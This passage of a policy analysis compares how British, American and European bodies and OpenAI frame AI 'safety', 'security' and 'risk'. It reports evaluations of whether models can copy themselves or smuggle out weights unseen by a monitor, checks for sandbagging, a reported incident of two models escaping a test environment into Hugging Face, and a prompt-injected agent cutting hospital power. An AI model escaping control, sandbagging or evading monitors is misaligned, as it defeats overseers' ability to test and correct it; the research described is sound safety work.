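Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, was concerned that the government had cut bias from the scope of its renamed safety institute. He feared that ministers would not address a range of harms they had promised to tackle.

In his letter, Kyle answered that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or checking that systems are fit for use. This resembles Albergotti's argument that one agency should not have every task. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if the other programmes last and can examine the same models. But a grant competition does not give fairness researchers the access to unreleased models that the institute's scientists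 have. In July 2026, the government also broke up Kyle's old department. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute to the Cabinet Office and online safety to the culture department, but does not mention the fairness programme.

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute that often criticises large technology companies, had a different objection. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she feared that the UK institute would be too lenient about military AI. Frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and an enemy might extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get such systems approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept separate from partnerships with industry. On the day Kyle announced the new name, his department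 also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A different unit had negotiated the agreement, but Anthropic's models were among those the UK institute tested.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". The testing agreement at Bletchley Park and the national security experts on the advisory board support his claim, which is plausible as a description of where the team he built put most of its effort. But it does not fit what the government had promised, which is what the critics were describing. In the institute's written remit, DSIT had given systemic discrimination the same standing as cybercrime and loss of control.

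### Research under the new name

The institute's later agenda covers six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The work on crime follows most directly from the new mandate. Researchers wrote questions asking for help with offences such as embezzlement, put them to various models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. They acknowledged that these tests measured only whether a model would comply with a single written request. They planned a study with human participants, which is needed to find out whether a model helps a criminal more than an internet search does.

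The societal resilience team, whose work was new in 2025, planned to track how people and businesses use AI and to watch for large-scale risks, such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets and threats to the economy from changes in employment. The human influence team studied one-sided emotional bonds between users and chatbots, and planned to test whether taking a model's advice on health or relationships leaves people better or worse off. This research would cover a lonely 16-year-old's attachment to a companion chatbot, which few parents would first describe as a security problem.

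Bias is also hard to separate from other research topics. In one experiment, a player in a game must work out whether someone is lying about their gender, and an AI model can take either role. The experiment is partly meant to find out whether AI can deceive some groups of people more easily than others. If it found that older people were easier to deceive, that result would also belong in a study of unequal treatment.

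The institute's work on autonomous systems looks much like the loss-of-control research planned in 2023. It built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. The researchers also look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

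Grants followed a similar pattern. The first fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 per grant for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping capable systems under human oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. A larger fund, the Alignment Project, began with £15 million in July 2025, as reported in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

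The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment as making advanced AI systems "reliably act as we intend them to". It does not specify whether "we" means the developers, the users or the public, a question on which Clifford and Christiano had taken a position. It also describes alignment as crucial for the security of advanced AI systems. "Security", which had replaced "safety" in the institute's name, had come to cover the technical problem that many safety researchers considered central.

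The £27 million is a poor measure of Britain's own priorities, because some of it came from companies and foundations. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and other backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The AI Security Institute put its own budget at £66 million a year. The outside money is also relevant to Khlaaf's demand for independence, since the institute evaluates models made by some of the companies that support its grants.

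In 2023 the government had called loss of control the least likely of the risks the institute covered, but by late 2026 it had become more prominent. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider covering it in the rules around a cyber security bill, and would plan for serious incidents involving AI agents. On 30 November, less than two years after the institute became a security body, its directors published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's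 ability to control them.

### From safety to "demonstrable risks" in the United States

Kamala Harris announced the American institute during her visit to London, where she also defined AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum" of risk. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute worked with a consortium of outside researchers.

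In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, NIST sent the consortium's members a new research agreement. Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The government now used "bias" to mean a model's political slant, whereas the earlier agreement had encouraged work on discrimination by race, gender or age. Reducing a model's bias could therefore mean unrelated things under the two agreements.

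That June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for back doors in adversaries' AI systems and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

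If "demonstrable" means that the harm has already happened, biological attacks planned with AI might not have qualified. The department listed biosecurity anyway, so it presumably meant that a test can show a model is able to cause the harm. Loss of control could then qualify too, because British researchers were already testing whether models could copy themselves, but Lutnick's statement does not mention it. The statement also omits discrimination, which is among the easiest AI harms to demonstrate, since an auditor can submit the same application under two names and compare the answers. The list seems to reflect a judgement about which harms matter as much as one about evidence.

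CAISI's mandate also differs from the British one in how it treats foreign models. Kyle told his institute to test models "wherever they come from", arguing that a security risk is the same whatever its source. CAISI would test American models too, but it had separate instructions on the dangers of using adversaries' systems and on the state of international competition. Its mandate therefore treats the possibility that another country might win that competition as part of the problem.

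### Stronger intervention without the word "safety"

The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US institute and promised less regulation, but in 2026 it did more to control the release of AI models than the Biden administration had.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the order told national security agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, then create a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days for review before release, but the final order allowed 30, according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*.

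Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which at first went only to a small set of American companies.

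The simplest explanation is that AI had become much better at the things the administration already feared. CAISI's mandate put cybersecurity first. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* reports that an earlier Mythos model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the British institute thought it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model before it. A government already worried about cyberattacks could find this alarming without redefining the problem.

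National security also came with stronger legal powers than safety did. The American safety institute had relied on companies' consent, and it would have needed a new law to block a release. Export controls, a national security power, already existed.

Other explanations are political. The LessWrong post saw the order as a win for officials worried about safety over those who wanted faster development, which would mean that officials were still concerned about safety after the word was dropped. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration was governing as it usually did, through broad executive discretion, rather than turning towards regulating risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not especially frightened by Fable and wanted to punish Anthropic, which had tried to insist on limits to the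 military use of its models. The restrictions on OpenAI suggest that revenge was not the whole explanation, but it may still have played a part in the treatment of Anthropic, which had to take down models that people were already using.

Published rules would help to decide between these accounts, but there are none. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June from a different political position. The remedy shows that officials thought the wrong people might get hold of a powerful model, but not how powerful a model must be to concern them, or whether that depends on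 who made it.

On 29 September, Trump signed another order, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described this as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, but *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one.

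Researchers had used "superintelligence" for machines that surpass people at nearly everything. The government's sense of "super intelligence" also covers a cheap program that sorts housing applications. The new usage makes the older worry harder to discuss. If a senator proposes a limit on superintelligence, an official can reply that the country has used it safely for years, and both will be right because they mean different things.

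Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate agreement the same day. The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments that Trump praised as "morally binding". In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A White House programme was using the word "safety" again, 21 months after NIST dropped it from its research agreement. These measures are also closer to the older idea of safety than an export ban is, because auditors can look for faults that have nothing to do with foreigners.

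### A network for measurement

The institutes' international network began with an agreement in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety. It first met in San Francisco that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names, so keeping the old title would have been awkward regardless of the members' views on safety.

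The new title makes measurement the shared task and implies that the problem is a lack of reliable tests. Plenty of evidence supports this. The British institute's agenda describes inconsistent methods, immature tools and haphazard data analysis across the field. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations.

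Governments can also agree on measurement when they agree on little else. An American official who associates "safety" with censorship and a British one who worries about losing control of AI can both want to know how many times to repeat a test before trusting the result. But they still have to choose what to test. A precise score for knowledge of chemical weapons does not show whether a model treats tenants fairly. A score also does not establish the level at which somebody should stop a release, and the network's new name does not commit its members to finding that level.

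### Three meanings of "security"

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent manage part of its network. If a criminal sends an email with hidden instructions and the agent cuts off power to a hospital, this is a failure of security in the sense of protection from attackers, and the remedy might be a filter on incoming messages. If ministers forbid the company to use a Chinese model, they are protecting the state, even if the model has never malfunctioned. If the agent switches off an alarm because the alarm slows it down, the problem is control of the model itself. This case involves no attacker, and the model may come from a highly trusted company.

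Kyle's letter used "security" in all these senses within two pages. The ambiguity probably helped the institute, since it could keep studying loss of control under a name that suited a defence conference. It becomes misleading when someone treats success in one sense as proof of success in another. A company can protect its model's weights from thieves, for example, and still have a model that disobeys its operators. Khlaaf's objection to military AI rests on the same distinction, because a model that an army adopts to strengthen the state might give attackers a new way in.

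The senses can also conflict. In September 2026, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute had no legal power to insist on access, which, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, depends on the companies' goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The institute regained access after 17 days. Having American agencies review the models first may have served American national security, but for those 17 days the British institute, one of the few teams able to test whether a new model would escape human control, could not do so.

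Germany plans to deal with the ambiguity by dividing the work. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the core of the planned institute will cover "security" through the federal cyber security office and "safety" through the agency that regulates networks such as electricity and telecoms. Everyday German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both. Under this division, the first agency would handle the criminal's email and the second would handle the disabled alarm. If the email had told the agent to disable the alarm, both agencies could claim the case.

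## The European Union: risk tiers and systemic risk

The European Union built its main AI law, the AI Act, around "risk", which let legislators avoid choosing between "safety" and "security". One part of the Act deals with risks from what people use AI for, and another with risks from what the most capable models can do.

The European Commission, which drafts the Union's laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI into tiers by risk. During negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

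### Four tiers for uses of AI

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions; scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Banned |
| High | Marking exams; sorting job applications; credit scoring; robot-assisted surgery | Allowed if the system meets requirements on risk management, data and human oversight |
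| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Allowed if people can tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters; most video games | No new duties |

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the Union already regulates, or because its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, including education, employment, policing and migration.

The same software can fall into more than one tier, because the tier depends on purpose and setting. An employer generally may not use AI to read its staff's emotions, but a shop may use similar software on its customers to choose which advertisements to show them, provided it meets the high-risk rules. The shop must also put up a visible notice, as the journalist Gao Ya (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

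The housing office's model would almost certainly be high-risk, even if it is old and cheap, because it helps decide who gets public support. A far more capable model that only writes birthday poems would fall into a lower tier. These rules imply that AI is dangerous when it decides something important about a person, and they depend on legislators being able to list most of those uses in advance.

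### The two problems in the Commission's documents

Pham and Davies (2024), in *What problems is the AI act solving?*, used Bacchi's method to analyze the Act, working back from its risk tiers. They also studied documents that the Commission and its High-Level Expert Group on AI published between April 2018 and April 2021, when the Act was proposed.

The study found two problem representations. One is that Europe needs AI in order to be productive. A 2020 white paper, for instance, promised gains that would make European industry more competitive. The other is that some AI threatens the rights of European citizens. The first is a reason to promote AI and the second a reason to restrain it, but as Bacchi explains in a summary of the study, the idea of risk makes them "cohere". If only some uses are risky, the Commission can restrict those and promote the rest.

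The documents also repeatedly present trustworthy, ethical "AI made in Europe" as a goal. If customers prefer AI they can trust, protecting rights helps European companies sell it, so rights protection and competitiveness need not conflict.

Pham and Davies ask whose rights this policy protects. They doubt that "citizens" includes people on the move, such as refugees, and ask whether the documents consider AI's effects outside Europe. They also think the documents portray citizens mainly as market participants. They acknowledge that their sources leave out the influence of companies, the media, national governments and campaigners.

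The final Act did little to settle these doubts. In March 2024, the campaign coalition #ProtectNotSurveil complained in *A dangerous precedent* that the Act created a separate legal framework for policing, migration control and national security, gave major migration databases until 2030 to comply, and overlooked the export of AI that it banned at home. The Act's text makes the objection about exports easy to understand. The scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that put AI on the Union's market, so a company that sold a banned system only to a police force outside the Union might escape it.

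The study's documents all predate ChatGPT's release and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The two problems Pham and Davies describe therefore explain the tiers better than they explain the rules legislators added later.

### Rules for the most capable models

Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, has three parts:

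- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

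Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of training computation as a stand-in. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without stopping, would reach that total in about 116 days.

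A fixed threshold becomes less useful over time because chips get faster and companies spend more, so ordinary models eventually cross it, while better algorithms may let a highly capable model stay below it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules wrote in 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

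The tiers could not cover a model with no particular purpose. The chapter on general-purpose models implies that a model's capabilities can make it dangerous before anyone decides how to use it.

### Where the Code of Practice puts discrimination

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives companies one way to comply. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

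- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

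Signatories must also compile a list of other risks that might be systemic. The Code gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and the welfare of non-humans. Each signatory then decides which of the listed risks meet all three parts of the legal definition. For example, it must consider discrimination, but if it concludes that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, it need not consider it further.

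Fundamental rights looked more prominent early in the drafting. DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft* reports that the first of that draft's six guiding principles was alignment with the Union's laws and values, including its Charter of Fundamental Rights. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and privacy were on a list of optional risks.

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, argued that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by requiring a cause-and-effect link between a risk and high-impact capabilities. It pointed out that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models.

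The drafters' reading fits the definition, which says "specific to". Some evidence also suggests that discrimination lacks this link to capability. In the benchmark study by Ren and colleagues, a model's score for treating groups equally had only a low correlation with its general ability. But the narrow reading gives the recital little effect. The low correlation also means that nobody should expect discrimination to disappear as models improve. The drafters also kept manipulation on the compulsory list, although less advanced models can mislead people too.

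Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting raised further objections in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They complained that the third draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis" and did not show companies where to begin an investigation. At least one commitment applied only to systemic risks that companies had themselves identified. The groups also thought the draft departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which recognised risks to fundamental rights.

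The final Code made small concessions to them. It includes discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it requires signatories to draw on the examples when they compile their lists, but each company still decides what goes on its list.

Companies mostly objected that the Code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Meta objected to the whole Code rather than to its treatment of discrimination, but a shorter compulsory list does suit companies because each risk on it requires expensive tests. Lobbying may have helped to shorten the list. The wish to match other countries' approaches, which the Code lists among its considerations, may have helped too. The drafters could also have arrived at the same four risks through their reading of the definition, without any lobbying.

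### Checking a use and testing a model

The two parts of the Act have different remedies.

| | High-risk uses | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What people examine | A system with a stated purpose, such as sorting job applications | A model that people can use for almost anything |
| Main checks before release | Risk management, data governance and a conformity assessment | Model evaluations and a report to the Commission's AI Office |
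| Main safeguards afterwards | Human oversight | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
| Who enforces the rules | Mainly national authorities | The AI Office |

A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the law's requirements before it goes on the market. The idea comes from product safety law, which works well when engineers know what a product is for. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit call the law a medley of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that it may not deliver enough of either. Inspectors can load a lift until its brakes fail, but they have no similar test for how much unfairness a tenant should have to accept.

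Human oversight depends on someone being able to notice a mistake. A clerk who reads the landlord's letter could reopen the four hundred families' files. Oversight would be much less useful if a model were helping someone design a weapon at home, where no clerk would see the exchange.

Under the Code, evaluators therefore look for dangerous abilities before release. They should try at least as hard to bring out those abilities as someone misusing the model would, and guard against the model deliberately doing badly on tests. The Code describes 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

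For each of the four compulsory risks, the company sets its own measurable tiers, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. The tiers are based largely on capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
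- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company's control
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

A cyberattack probably has an earlier reporting deadline than a death because it can spread while the company is still writing its report. Because of the last item, rights also have a firmer place in incident reporting than in the choice of risks to assess, so a company might never test for discrimination as a systemic risk but still have to report it if it occurs.

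### Two meanings of "risk"

The Act's general definition of risk is the usual one from safety engineering, but the two parts of the law cover different harms. The tiers cover threats to even one person's rights, while the rules for models cover only harms that can spread widely and come from advanced capabilities. Unlike some American laws, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

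One label can therefore apply without the other. The housing office's old model is high-risk but has no systemic risk, whereas an application that writes birthday poems may be a low-risk use of a model with systemic risk.

Some harms may escape both the risk tiers and the systemic-risk rules. Suppose fifty cities use the same advanced model to assess requests for help with rent, and it wrongly refuses 100 families from poor districts in each city, or 5,000 in total. The harm has spread through everyone who bought the model. But if a much weaker model would have made the same mistakes, the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Each city has to check its own system, but may not notice the pattern across all fifty.

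There is a reasonable case for leaving discrimination to the rules on uses. The developer may not know that a city is using its model for housing, while the city knows its applicants and can change its procedures. The case is weaker when only the developer can correct the model, or when the rules on uses have not yet taken effect.

The Act defines "systemic risk" separately, so the two meanings of "risk" are not a drafting mistake. But people equivocate when they treat evidence about one kind of risk as proof about the other. For example, a developer that finds its model's systemic risks acceptable has not shown that the model is fit to decide rental applications.

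### A delay for uses and enforcement for models

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone those rules to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight stayed the same, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

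The official explanation, that the standards and national authorities weren't ready, is plausible. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards that companies need to show they comply. According to Gao, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its point of contact.

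The economic argument was also prominent. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes how the amendment's supporters talked of simplification and Europe's competitiveness, which recalls the first of Pham and Davies's two problems. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

Legislators postponed duties instead of abolishing them, which suggests that competitiveness was not their only concern. They also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. In the Code, such images are only examples of a risk that signatories should consider. The amendment also lets more companies and public bodies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. This helps because a city, for example, can't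 easily tell whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to that group.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of "safety component", which affects which companies have to follow the high-risk rules. Legislators worried that the original wording put too many systems in the high-risk tier. Under the amendment, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on a passenger has such a function, but software that only shortens the wait for the lift does not.

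The rules for AI models took effect on schedule. Providers had owed these duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

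In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the Union had learned of the incident from a company blog post. In September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

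The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers well. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

For now, the Act offers the families in the housing case much less. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply, but the Commission considers existing law insufficient for AI. The Act will not require the housing office's model to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

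## Catastrophe thresholds in company frameworks and state laws

The European Code of Practice makes companies set risk tiers for their own models, which the largest companies were already doing. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such "responsible scaling policies". OpenAI published the first version of its own plan in December 2023. American states have since written the idea into law, with thresholds for catastrophe set in casualties and dollars.

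These plans, usually called frontier safety frameworks, all work in roughly the same way. A company chooses the abilities it most fears in a model and describes the level at which each becomes dangerous. It decides in advance what protection a model needs at that level, then tests new models for those abilities.

### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

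The company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the ability to cause harm, and a way to measure the ability. The harm must be severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

Three kinds of ability passed in April 2025, and each has two thresholds.

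| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training to create a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
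| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer for each of them would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making 20 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate every four weeks, for several months |

Testing starts with automated evaluations, which OpenAI runs on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined criminal might get past the refusals. If the score passes a level set in advance, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. It treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to bring out its abilities.

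A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Safeguards against malicious users include refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Others guard against the model itself, and for these OpenAI might show that the model can't carry out the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that its overseers would catch it in time. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

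Judging from these remedies, the problem is a model that suddenly lets someone do what only experts or states could do before, or that does it unprompted. The framework assumes that OpenAI will build the model and sets out how well it must be guarded. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements, provided that the company says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

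### Persuasion leaves the list and comes back

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. It reserved the Critical level for a model whose content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI would handle persuasion outside the framework, by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and continuing to investigate influence operations. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria.

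OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. If a model wrote propaganda that swung a national election, nobody would die that day and voters could choose differently next time, so the harm would be neither instantaneous nor clearly beyond remedy. This argument for excluding persuasion is weaker for the extreme ability described in 2023, because a model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could persuade an engineer to shut down a power station.

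thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made a similar objection. The blogger agreed that persuasion needs a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's own model o3, asked to assess the company's reasoning, called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), was more neutral and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was more worried that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was glad overall to see the framework updated.

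Other companies drew their lists differently. Google DeepMind's list includes weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the company added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats, and in April 2026 it added a further set of "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. All three companies' lists cover biological weapons, and none includes discrimination.

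In May 2026, manipulation reappeared in a second OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The European Code makes manipulation a compulsory risk, so this is unusually clear evidence that a legal definition changed a company's list of risks, though it changed the testing less. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but for manipulation it has only a short passage that calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, because an influence operation spread over hundreds of accounts is easier to see in real use than in a laboratory. But it also means that a new model doesn't have to meet any manipulation score before release.

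### What the framework obliges OpenAI to do

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies made voluntary commitments that included publishing a framework. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) asked what OpenAI's framework would make the company do. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry. They applied the theory by assessing whether each provision of the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows something.

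Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from the research literature into 24 categories. The framework calls for evaluations in three of them and research in another three. It allows evaluations in the other 18, which include discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, but doesn't call for them. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some of these risks outside the framework, as when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models for fairness and bias.

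According to one analysis, the framework requires nothing. The chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, sets its resources and can reject its recommendations. The leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision but is not required to.

Coggins and colleagues object that OpenAI's framework is only a PDF file, but that would be true of any voluntary policy, however strict. They also say that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" abilities, because OpenAI deleted the labels "low" and "medium". But those labels had never triggered extra safeguards, so deleting them changed little. Their claim that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee relied on a May 2024 announcement, and he had left the committee that September. They are still right on their main point, that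 the person who would lose most from a delayed product also has the last word inside the company unless the board steps in.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

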